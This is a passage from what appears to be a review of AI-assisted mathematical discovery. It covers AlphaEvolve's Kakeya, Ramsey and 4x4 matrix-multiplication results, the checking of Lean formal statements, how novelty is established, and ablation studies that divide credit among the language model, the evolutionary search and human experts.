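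Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in generalizer mode, scoring each program by the fraction of the space its sets filled, averaged over many large primes. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that works for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The evaluator could count the points for any given prime, but it could not prove a formula for every such prime.

The researchers then gave the program to Deep Think, a Gemini system that reasons in ordinary language, and asked for a formula and a proof. Deep Think derived

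p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

This gives 53 of 125 points when p is 5, and 697 of 2,197 when p is 13. The formula matched the sizes the researchers had recorded for several primes, which made the proof credible because a wrong formula this simple would be very unlikely to match them all. To be certain, they had AlphaProof translate the written proof into Lean. This worked because the proof was a long but fairly elementary counting argument, and Lean's mathematical library already contained everything it needed.

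The improvement is small, since the best earlier bound had the same first two terms and an unspecified remainder of at most a constant times p.

In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve again found a construction and Deep Think again wrote a proof, but the count now involved elliptic curves, which are given by equations such as y² = x³ − x. The number of solutions modulo p varies irregularly with p. For example, this equation has seven solutions modulo both 5 and 13. Deep Think could therefore give only an approximate size for the construction, with an error of at most a constant times p^(3/2).

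The proof was too hard for AlphaProof to formalize, and recorded sizes could neither confirm nor contradict the formula because the constant in its error term was unspecified. The researchers therefore had to check the proof by hand, and they did the same in five dimensions.

| Dimension | Size of the Kakeya set | How the researchers checked the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 | comparison with recorded sizes, then Lean |
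| 4 | p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + O(p^(3/2)) | by hand |
| 5 | p⁵/16 + 47p⁴/128 + 177p³/256 + O(p^(5/2)) | by hand |

The four-dimensional construction was also close to one in the literature. Apart from a three-dimensional slice of the space, the two were the same up to a trivial change of variables. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve the paper, but the model may have seen it in training or arrived at the same idea independently. Either way, the new part is a refinement of a known method.

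Formalization has advanced since then. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that an AI system formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems. The main result of one paper came from Aletheia, an agent based on Deep Think, and the Lean version of that paper is 8,513 lines long.

### Whether the statement says what people meant

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the person who wrote it intended. Suppose someone defines "evenly spaced" as `b - a = c - b`, where a, b and c are natural numbers. This looks right, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0. For 7, 5 and 4, both differences are 0, so the definition counts them as evenly spaced. Lean would accept a proof that any three different natural numbers are evenly spaced when listed from largest to smallest.

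Such errors occur in practice. Moalla and colleagues' system disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis. Grigori Perelman had proved the actual conjecture in the early 2000s. For Erdős problem 125, AlphaProof Nexus first solved a version that used natural density, which exists only if the share of numbers in the set approaches a limit. That version was weaker than the intended question because showing that the share has no limit would answer it. The team changed the statement to use lower density, and the system solved that too.

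Flawed formal statements are likely to be overrepresented among a system's successes because they are often much easier to prove or disprove than correct ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements are flawed, and a system settles 90 percent of those but only 2.5 percent of the correct ones. It will settle 18 flawed statements and about 25 correct ones, so roughly two in five of its apparent discoveries will be spurious, even though every proof is valid.

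At present, people do most of the checking of formal statements. After each solution to an Erdős problem, experts on Tsoukalas and colleagues' team confirmed that the Lean statement matched the original. This takes far less work than checking the proof, since a statement and its definitions may fill a page while the proof runs to thousands of lines. Readers also have to check which claims the formal proof covers. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote a Lean proof that a certain quantity grows with exponent one half, and the researchers checked its meaning by hand. But a sharper bound in the same work has only an ordinary written proof.

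Software can partly check whether a formal statement matches the original. Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate 492 conjectures about integer sequences into Lean, and required the system to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms before it attempted the conjecture. This test covers only finitely many terms and has the same limits as a program evaluator, so people still reviewed the results and accepted 44. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, describe a platform that audits each translation for added hypotheses, missing cases and weakened conclusions, then locks the statement so that later edits cannot change it. They note that a successful proof check still doesn't show that the translation was faithful.

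Sometimes the original wording of a problem is ambiguous. A problem on a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two families of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus settled it for real-valued functions, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample for the complex case, which the researchers stated in Lean and the system proved correct.

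## New constructions and algorithms found by program search

A verifier can confirm that a result is correct, but not that it is new. To judge novelty, someone has to compare the result with published work and decide how much it differs. Most results of program search have been rediscoveries or small numerical improvements reached by familiar methods. A few constructions led people to general theorems, and one algorithm beat a record that had stood for 56 years.

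### The 67 problems

When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported that it had matched the best known result on about 75 percent of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in 20 percent. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) complained that they had published only the problems with improved results. Later that year, Georgiev and colleagues described all 67 problems they had tried, including the failures.

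AlphaEvolve probably recalled some of the results it rediscovered. For example, the Hausdorff–Young inequality limits the size of a function's Fourier transform, and a bell curve is the extreme case. AlphaEvolve proposed the bell curve almost at once, whereas an ordinary optimizer would have built up a numerical approximation to it.

The Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is a better test, because the models did not seem to connect its score with the literature. The best constant is about 1.5675, though mathematicians once conjectured that it was 1.5. AlphaEvolve reached only 1.508. When it had to write a general rule, it stopped at 1.5, and hints from the literature took it no further than about 1.533.

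The researchers also disguised a problem about the distribution of prime numbers, saying only that the score was related to number theory. AlphaEvolve still identified the Möbius function, a standard tool in the field, as relevant. It reached a bound of 0.938, short of the 0.993 that mathematicians can get by the same approach.

It is often hard to say whether a search has failed. AlphaEvolve found no counterexamples to Sendov's conjecture about polynomials, Crouzeix's about matrices or Sidorenko's about networks, but there are none to find if the conjectures are true. It also searched for large sets of whole numbers in which no two members differ by a perfect square. It quickly reproduced the best known building block, a set of 12 numbers modulo 205, but found nothing better. Earlier researchers had already used specialized solvers to rule out anything better for moduli up to 733.

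AlphaEvolve's clear failures were on problems where others got better results. For a version of the uncertainty principle in Fourier analysis, it found an upper bound of 0.3216, weaker than the 0.3102 in unpublished work by three mathematicians. When it spread 200 points over a sphere, the two closest were 0.26082 apart, just short of the record of 0.26099. When it looked for polynomials with coefficients of 1 and −1 whose size varies little around the unit circle, its results were comparable with earlier ones up to about degree 40 but worse at higher degrees.

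Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that people had missed because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so long. They don't expect it to help where progress needs a deep new insight. This is close to Howard's view that language models recombine what people already know. But the constructions themselves were new, which counts against the limit proposed by skeptics.

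### Better numbers by familiar means

The kissing number in 11 dimensions is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 592 to 593, while the best upper bound is 868. Davis pointed out that two earlier teams had reached 592 with methods that also gave results in other dimensions, and he suspected their work was mathematically more interesting. His view seems fair, since one extra sphere closes about 0.4 percent of the gap between the bounds and Georgiev and colleagues report no general idea behind it.

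People and programs have taken turns improving the bound for the second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better. AlphaEvolve raised the best bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a function in the direction that most improves its score. In a later, longer run, AlphaEvolve also found gradient methods and reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. The program that Kravatskiy and colleagues evolved reached 0.9512 on its own and 0.96258 after a person modified it to start from AlphaEvolve's function.

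Kravatskiy and colleagues also used their program for packing 11 hexagons to pack other numbers of hexagons. They judged novelty by comparing these packings with a collection of human packings and with the results of general-purpose optimization software that uses no language model. The table gives the side length of the enclosing hexagon, so lower is better.

| Hexagons | Human | Optimization software | ImprovEvolve | ImprovEvolve with human edits |
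|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.9434 | 3.9249 | 3.9245 | 3.9245 |
| 12 | 4.0000 | 3.9417 | 3.9416 | 3.9416 |
| 14 | 4.2724 | 4.2690 | 4.2724 | 4.2690 |
| 15 | 4.4541 | 4.4477 | 4.4473 | 4.4473 |
| 16 | 4.5363 | 4.5279 | 4.5275 | 4.5275 |
| 17 | 4.6188 | about 4.614 | 4.6188 | 4.6136 |
| 23 | 5.4286 | about 5.413 | 5.4848 | 5.4000 |

Most of these leads are tiny, and the one claimed for 14 hexagons doesn't show at four decimal places. The optimization software also beat AlphaEvolve's packings of 11 and 12 hexagons, so a language model wasn't necessary to find packings that good.

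A record can also be weak because few people have tried to beat it. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* reports ten new records for packing between 101 and 114 circles of any sizes into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The gains were 2.4 to 5.4 percent, using the model cost $27.72, and Packomania, the database that keeps these records, accepted all ten. But the starting program, a fairly standard optimizer, had already beaten all ten previous records before the model changed it, and accounts for about three quarters of the total gain.

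The old records alone were reason to suspect that some could be beaten. A tiny circle always fits into a gap somewhere, so the best possible total rises with the number of circles. Yet the old record for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101. Adding a few tiny circles to the old packing of 101 would have beaten four of the ten records.

Ramsey numbers are a harder target, because mathematicians have worked on them for decades. R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every network of n points contains either r points that are all linked to one another or s points with no links among them. Finding a network of n points that contains neither proves that R(r, s) is at least n + 1. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to improve nine lower bounds listed in a survey that Stanisław Radziszowski keeps up to date.

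| | R(3,13) | R(3,18) | R(4,13) | R(4,14) | R(4,15) | R(4,16) | R(4,18) | R(4,19) | R(4,20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 99 | 138 | 147 | 158 | 170 | 205 | 213 | 234 |
| AlphaEvolve | 61 | 100 | 139 | 148 | 159 | 174 | 209 | 219 | 237 |

Five months later, *Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252* (Yu, 2026) raised the last of these bounds from 237 to 252. Yu arranged 251 points in a circle and linked each pair whose distance was one of 32 chosen values. A 2015 construction for R(4,22) had taken its distances from the fourth powers modulo 313, and Yu tried the analogous classes based on fifth powers modulo 251. A standard random search within those classes found the network, and a desktop computer confirmed the harder of its two properties in about 1.5 seconds.

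AlphaEvolve's program for R(4,20) also started from circular networks, so it was searching near Yu's construction, but it didn't find it. Yu's idea was a small variation on a published one, and these systems are supposed to be good at that kind of recombination. AlphaEvolve's bound of 237 was new, but it wasn't close to the best that known methods could achieve.

In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) ask how many 1s a table of 0s and 1s can hold if no three rows and three columns have 1s at all nine crossings. Using OpenEvolve, at $15 to $30 per table size, they found tables with 116 ones for 11 rows and 21 columns, 121 for 11 by 22, and 132 for 12 by 22. These counts are the maximum possible, because mathematicians had already proved that no table of those sizes can hold more.

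The team also gives lower bounds for 41 other sizes, which it believes are the first published. Without earlier bounds for comparison, the best guide to their quality is a test on seven sizes whose exact values were known. The search reached the maximum for four and fell short for three, so many of the 41 bounds can probably be improved.

### Constructions that people generalized

A finite construction can matter more if it suggests a pattern. *Researcher-in-the-Loop Evolutionary Discovery of Entanglement-Assisted Quantum Code Families* (Baek, Won and Kim, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for codes that protect quantum information from errors. These codes send a message through n particles, using entangled pairs that the sender and receiver shared beforehand. A code of distance d can correct errors in up to (d − 1)/2 of the n particles, rounded down.

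AlphaEvolve found good codes for n = 7, 9 and 11. At the researchers' direction, the language model Claude Fable 5 identified a pattern in these codes and drafted a general construction and a proof, which the researchers corrected and checked. The construction gives a code of distance n − 1 for every odd n from 5 upward. Each code carries one quantum bit and needs n − 3 entangled pairs. Another version covers particles with more than two states.

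This family, together with a simple rule for adding entangled pairs, closed 54 gaps between the best known code and the proven limit in a public table. The algebra software Magma recomputed the properties of individual codes, and Lean checked the algebraic core of the general proof. To check novelty, the team compared its codes with the table as of July 17, 2026, and found the relevant entries unchanged in September. This check is reasonable but can miss a published code that nobody has added to the table.

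Two of the 67 problems led to similar follow-up work. One is the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, which is about how much randomness different combinations of two random numbers can have. AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.612 to 1.668, and the researchers then asked it to solve hundreds of variants at once. The solutions resembled bell curves restricted to whole numbers. Guided by this shape, they proved how the best constant behaves across an infinite range of variants.

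The other is about Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets. AlphaEvolve built them from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyze. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces and some random choices, which gave a better bound than both AlphaEvolve's and the best in the literature.

Sometimes people prove a general theorem first, then search for a finite object to use in it. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), an earlier paper with the same main title as the Ramsey study, took this approach to questions about what fast algorithms can guarantee. One problem is to split the points of a random network, in which every point has four links, into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. If a certain conjecture holds, a finite network with the right properties limits how well any fast algorithm can bound the share of links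 that can run between the groups. AlphaEvolve found a network that strengthened this limit to 113/124. Nagda and colleagues say that designing the surrounding proof took significant human effort.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices is the strongest candidate for a new method rather than a new record. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. The blog Computational Complexity (2022) noted that nobody had beaten 49 for ordinary numbers. AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, had reached 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

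In May 2025 AlphaEvolve reached 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The figure itself was not new, because a method from the 1960s also takes 48 multiplications. It uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, which this identity handles with two multiplications, for a total of 32. The terms like x₁x₂ depend only on a row of the first matrix, and those like y₁y₂ only on a column of the second. Each row and each column needs two of these terms, which adds 16 multiplications and brings the total to 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 with a method that involves dividing by 2. A later method avoids the division, according to MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*.

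But the identity is true only if x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂, which holds for numbers but generally not for matrices. This matters because methods like Strassen's are mainly used to cut a large matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, treat each block as a single entry, and repeat the process inside the blocks. AlphaEvolve's method, like Strassen's, never swaps the order of a product, so it works at every level. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of it take about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. It was the first method with 48 multiplications that doesn't rely on swapping and works outside the special arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

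Davis doubted the practical value, partly because the method multiplies complex numbers even when the matrices are real. One complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the new method could be slower than Strassen's. Within a few weeks, Dumas and Pernet (2025) removed this objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They found a change of variables that turns AlphaEvolve's method into one with only rational coefficients. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (March 2026) presented a version with smaller rounding errors.

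Specialists have accepted the result as new. A catalogue of matrix multiplication methods at the University of Lille credits AlphaEvolve with the original method, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* sets 47 multiplications over the complex numbers as an open challenge. But Davis is still right that much faster methods exist in theory for enormous matrices, although they are useless in practice.

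AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical optimizer, editing its starting values, loss function and other settings. The optimizer, rather than AlphaEvolve's own reasoning, then found the method that uses 48 multiplications. Gradient-based optimization is a well-known procedure, so this fits premise 1 of the skeptic's argument, but the output was an algorithm that experts had failed to find since 1969.

Claims of new search methods are weaker. Nagda and colleagues believe that AlphaEvolve's search strategy for R(4,10) does not appear in the literature, but it only matched the existing bound. Programs found for one Ramsey number also did not seem to work for others.

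### Algorithms in use at Google

Google has also used AlphaEvolve on its own software and hardware. The table gives figures from Novikov and colleagues' May 2025 announcement and their update a year later.

| Application | Reported effect | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling work in data centers | recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources | 2025 |
| Matrix multiplication routine for Gemini | 23% faster, which cut training time by 1% | 2025 |
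| FlashAttention, a routine used in language models | up to 32.5% faster | 2025 |
| Spanner, a database | 20% less data written to storage for each request | 2026 |
| Compiler settings | software takes up nearly 9% less storage | 2026 |
| Neural network for planning power flow in electricity grids | finds a workable solution in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | 2026 |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | 2026 |
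| Circuits for a quantum processor | 10 times lower error | 2026 |

AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. In two days, it helped find rules for managing cached data that had previously taken people months to develop.

These are useful results, and the scheduling program had been running for more than a year by the first announcement. A saving of 0.7 percent is large for a company with so many computers. But the gains are mostly over Google's own earlier software, only Google and its partners have measured them, and Google hasn't published enough for outsiders to judge whether the methods are new. Davis found the first set of gains impressive but said he couldn't evaluate them for the same reason. The comparisons can also make a result look better than it is. The 14 percent for power grids, for example, was the same neural network's earlier success rate, which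 doesn't show how well other methods do.

### Establishing that a result is new

The simplest obstacle is that nobody can search the whole literature. A result may be in an old paper under a different name, or in a table that its maintainers haven't updated. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 110 mathematical problems that had been posed as open and were solved in 2026. They screened the candidates for earlier solutions, but a later review removed one whose answer was already in the literature.

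The answer may also have been in the model's training data. Nagda and colleagues left out two small Ramsey cases because AlphaEvolve had reproduced networks that the model had memorized. A score that beats the published record is better evidence of discovery than one that only matches it, because the model cannot have copied an object that nobody had published, although it may still have copied the idea behind it.

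Tests of rediscovery try to rule out copying by using problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training ended. Yao and colleagues gave seven AI agents 40 of their solved problems and required proofs that two Lean checkers accepted. Without web access, each agent solved between zero and seven. With web access, the best agent solved 27, but it nearly always downloaded the published solution first, so scores obtained with web access can greatly overstate a system's ability to make discoveries.

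Dates alone don't prevent contamination, because the published solutions to 55 of the 110 problems credit an AI system with the key mathematics, and a later model from the same developer may have learned from that work. Yao and colleagues therefore exclude these problems for the affected models. The agents' low scores may also understate what they can do, since the strongest agents often gave up on hard problems before their time ran out.

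The agents in that study wrote proofs, so their scores don't apply to AlphaEvolve, but a similar test would work for program search. Yu published the 251-point network in August 2026, so it isn't in the training data of a model trained before then. If AlphaEvolve used such a model and reached the bound of 252 without web access or a hint that 252 was possible, it could not have done so by copying Yu's network.

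## How much the model, the search and the human expert each contribute

A new and correct result may be weak evidence of the ability of the language model that helped find it. Thane Ruthenis argued this in a discussion under the forum post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, using a thought experiment in which trillions of simulated people each draw a random text a million times per second and publish only the texts that contain important proofs. They would eventually make discoveries, but nobody would credit the random text. Ruthenis thinks discoveries made with language models are broadly similar. On this view, the model needs far fewer tries because it writes sensible text more often than chance would, but the important work is choosing which problems to give it and which outputs to keep.

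In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, an automatic evaluator selects which outputs to keep, so on one view the credit for the results belongs to the evaluator, the search loop and the people who set them up.

At the opposite extreme, a model that wrote a correct proof every time would need no filter, and nobody would credit the filter for its discoveries. Both cases show only that a good enough version of one part can make up for a poor version of the other. A more useful question is how much extra work a system needs when one part gets worse.

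### How many samples a worse generator needs

One trillion of Ruthenis's simulated people would draw 10^18 texts per second, or about 4 × 10^35 over the age of the universe, which is roughly the number of possible strings of 18 printable characters. In that time they would probably produce any given 18-character string, but almost certainly not a given 25-character one.

A 200-character priority function is one of about 10^395 possible strings. Even if 10^100 of those worked equally well, random typing would need about 10^295 tries, too many ever to finish. FunSearch needed about two million programs for one of its harder targets. The model's better odds of writing a working program, which Ruthenis mentions as a qualification, therefore account for nearly all of the reduction in tries.

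Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested a much stronger baseline than random text. They kept FunSearch's skeleton, evaluator and evolutionary search, but replaced the model with random edits to the code. An edit might insert a new variable holding the sum or logarithm of an existing one, or change or delete an operation. The goal was to find a complete symmetric admissible set, which has 3,003 vectors.

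Davis (2024) got the exact counts for the model's best run from one of FunSearch's developers and reports them in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*.

| Generator | Programs generated | Vectors short of 3,003 |
|---|---|---|
| None (seed program) | 0 | 1,161 |
| Codey, best of five runs | 840 | 468 |
| Codey, best of five runs | 88,548 | 75 |
| Codey, best of five runs | 1,732,100 | 0 |
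| Random edits | over 1 million | about 800 |
| Random edits | over 50 million | at least 240 |

With 88,548 programs, the model got closer than random edits did with more than 560 times as many. The random edits had stopped improving by then, so more samples might not have helped. They also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had tried to make sure the edits could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, and kept finding operations they had to add by hand.

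Selection still accounts for some of the progress. With it, a generator with no understanding of code got most of the way from the seed to the goal, further than the researchers had expected.

The quality of the model also matters, though how much depends on the problem. Codey completed the set in two of five runs, while StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, completed it in none of five. StarCoder's sets were still large enough to improve on the earlier lower bound for the growth of cap sets.

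Georgiev and colleagues compared two models in AlphaEvolve, one about 15 times as expensive as the other per input token and 30 times as expensive per output token. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one. If the calls were of similar length, the cheap model cost roughly a tenth as much for the same result, and beating the published bound cost only a few dollars. On harder problems the cheap model fell further behind, and for Nikodym sets it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones, perhaps because a weaker model adds variety.

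Ruthenis also required AI to do original work often, not just make isolated discoveries, and to do it without much tailoring by people. More samples alone cannot meet that condition. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that disclosures of software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026, and judges that discovery in mathematics has probably accelerated as well. For the widely used programs cURL and OpenSSL, most of the extra disclosures credit AI. This suggests that discoveries are no longer isolated, at least in security, but such counts cannot separate the model's work from that of the people using it.

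### Removing parts of FunSearch

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also removed other parts of FunSearch, one at a time, and ran each version five times on the same admissible-set problem.

| Version | Complete sets in five runs |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island instead of several | 0 |
| No evolution: every prompt contains only the seed program | 0 |
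| No skeleton: the program must list the vectors in order itself | 0 |

With only five runs, the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance, so the average size of the sets is better evidence. Removing the skeleton or the evolution reduced that average the most.

These tests cannot divide the credit among the skeleton, evolution and the model, because each would get all of it. The full system succeeded twice, but it never succeeded without the skeleton, without evolution, or with random edits in place of the model.

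A conventional solver, which uses no language model, gives another comparison. The researchers ran 1,024 copies of it in parallel for at least 50 hours each on admissible sets of five sizes. It completed only the smallest, while FunSearch completed four. With extra constraints that a mathematician had worked out by hand, the solver completed three. FunSearch completed all five once the researchers restricted it to a symmetry they had found in its earlier programs. Human insight helped both methods, but FunSearch completed more sizes without that help than the solver did with the extra constraints.

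### Simple baselines

In the 2023 ablation without evolution, Codey made no progress on a hard problem when sampled repeatedly from one prompt. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found that newer models often do make progress this way.

The two methods tested are very simple. In independent sampling, the model answers the same prompt up to 2,000 times, and the evaluator picks the best program at the end. In sequential sampling, the model writes 20 programs, then 20 more with three of the earlier ones in the prompt, and so on for ten rounds before starting over. The three programs are chosen at random from those that ran without errors in the previous round, regardless of score, so this method lacks the selection that is supposed to drive an evolutionary search.

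The comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, which has dozens of settings for choosing parents, maintaining variety and switching between models. Each method had the same short prompt and a budget of $20 per problem on nine of the mathematical problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. The table includes AlphaEvolve's results for reference, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
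|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
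| Largest to smallest distance, 16 points (lower is better) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts could change with more runs, but it showed no large advantage.

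Independent sampling also gives the clearest test of Ruthenis's argument. When the best of 2,000 independent programs matches the result of an elaborate search, the model must already write programs that good very roughly once in 2,000 attempts, so the filter contributes little. The programs themselves did much of the remaining work, since each could run its own optimization for up to five minutes. FunSearch's priority functions could not search in this way, which may be part of why FunSearch needed evolution and these systems did not.

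On the kissing number problem, all three methods ended far below the 592 that mathematicians already knew, so their similar scores show only that none of them could make progress for $20. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for larger budgets. They cite the simple version of AlphaProof Nexus, which eventually matched the full version. But the simple version cost more on two of the problems, so the more elaborate search may be worth using on the hardest cases.

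Results in other fields were mixed. With 50 programs per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems from ALE-bench, though only on the public tests, to which a search can overfit. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a specialized system, on six of ten Kaggle machine learning competitions, but independent sampling beat it on only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran on the first try, so the researchers had to let both baselines see error messages and fix their code.

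Selection can also do harm when the scores are noisy. In another experiment, each system designed a procedure for answering contest mathematics questions by calling a small model several times. Each system chose its best procedure using 90 graded answers, but the search had largely picked procedures that scored well by luck, and their accuracy dropped by more than 10 percent on a later year's contest. All of them did worse there than a simple majority vote over repeated answers.

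Researchers, rather than any search method, made the change that helped most on the mathematical problems. For the uncertainty inequality, every system searched for the best function built from four terms, as mathematicians had done before, and this lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical problems. With this reformulation, all three methods reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

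### What happens during a run

Final scores cannot show how a search arrived at them. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs in a dataset called EvoTrace, which covers four evolutionary systems, five models and 16 tasks (six mathematical and ten from ALE-bench). Each run had 100 rounds, and together the runs produced 10,672 different programs.

The winning program's chain of ancestors had a median length of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming ones, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that did not lead to that program.

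A language model sorted the edits into nine types. The most common was changing numerical constants, such as a step size. Architectural changes, which replace a core part of the algorithm with a different approach, made up about a tenth of all edits but were more likely to raise the score, with an odds ratio of 1.55. If other edits succeeded 20 percent of the time, an architectural change would succeed about 28 percent of the time. The odds ratio was 1.61 for edits that made the same computation faster and 3.58 for those that added or removed a software library.

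The last figure is the least reliable, because it rests on 104 edits and this was the only category in which the model's labels did not agree well with a person's. Also, an edit that scores higher than its parent does not necessarily set a record. Changes to constants were about 1.3 times as common among record-setting edits as among edits in general, so tuning had some value.

Some of the search effort looks wasted. In the median run, about 30 percent of added lines restored something deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. In one run the search changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, changed it back, deleted it again and later restored it once more. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as exact copies, but according to their appendix the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. The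 share of exact copies is probably lower. Still, the share of restored lines rose during 118 of the 121 runs, which suggests that these systems would benefit from a better record of what they have already tried.

One experiment replaced the later part of the search with ordinary tuning. The researchers took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model identify up to eight constants in each. They then tuned those constants with Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses the results so far to choose which values to try next. With only 24 evaluations, tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. For 15 of them, the researchers could compare the result with the best program from the whole run, and tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. In one geometry problem, the full run had reached 0.521, and tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

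This reduces the credit due to the later rounds of evolution, at least on mathematical tasks. It reduces the model's credit much less, because the model wrote the algorithm that the tuning started from and identified the constants worth tuning.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether breakthroughs were flukes. They took the prompts that had led to 36 record-setting programs and gave each one to a model ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs' median score was 76 percent of the original's. They take this as a sign that the gains are broadly reproducible. That seems generous, because a 76 percent score can be poor. On the problem of packing 26 circles, it would mean the radii add up to about 2.0, while even a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2.1 without special training.

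### What experts add

Experts affect the outcome through the prompt as well as the formulation. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles states the best known sum of the radii, suggests placing larger circles in the middle and recommends particular optimization routines. The system found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that just stated the task. Yet the expert prompt slightly lowered the scores of both simple baselines. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that its writers tailored it to the mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make, in which case part of their expertise was about the system rather than circle packing.

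Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem was using it. One example comes from their work on Nikodym sets. In a plane whose coordinates come from a finite number system with q elements, a set is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane has a line through it whose other points all lie in the set. The aim is to find a Nikodym set that leaves out as many of the plane's q² points as possible.

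When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q. For q = 10,201, which is 101², q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000. The researchers then reran the experiment, telling the system that a set of size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) was possible but not how to build one. It immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of q^(3/2) points, and later reached the full amount.

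The problem and the aim were the same in both experiments, so the hint appears to explain the different results, though the researchers describe only one comparison. The hint may have worked by pointing the model to something in its training data. The exponent 3/2 is characteristic of constructions that exist only when q is a perfect square, and such constructions were in the literature. Nobody could give this hint with confidence on an open problem, though an expert could guess a target and see whether it helps.

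Sometimes the expert contributes between two searches, as when Jordan Ellenberg noticed the symmetry in FunSearch's admissible sets. Davis notes that FunSearch had until then raised the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets only from 2.2180 to 2.2184, so more than four fifths of the gain to 2.2202 came afterwards. Davis gives Ellenberg 99.99 percent of the credit for this exchange, but that figure is too high, because Ellenberg found the symmetry in a program that FunSearch had written.

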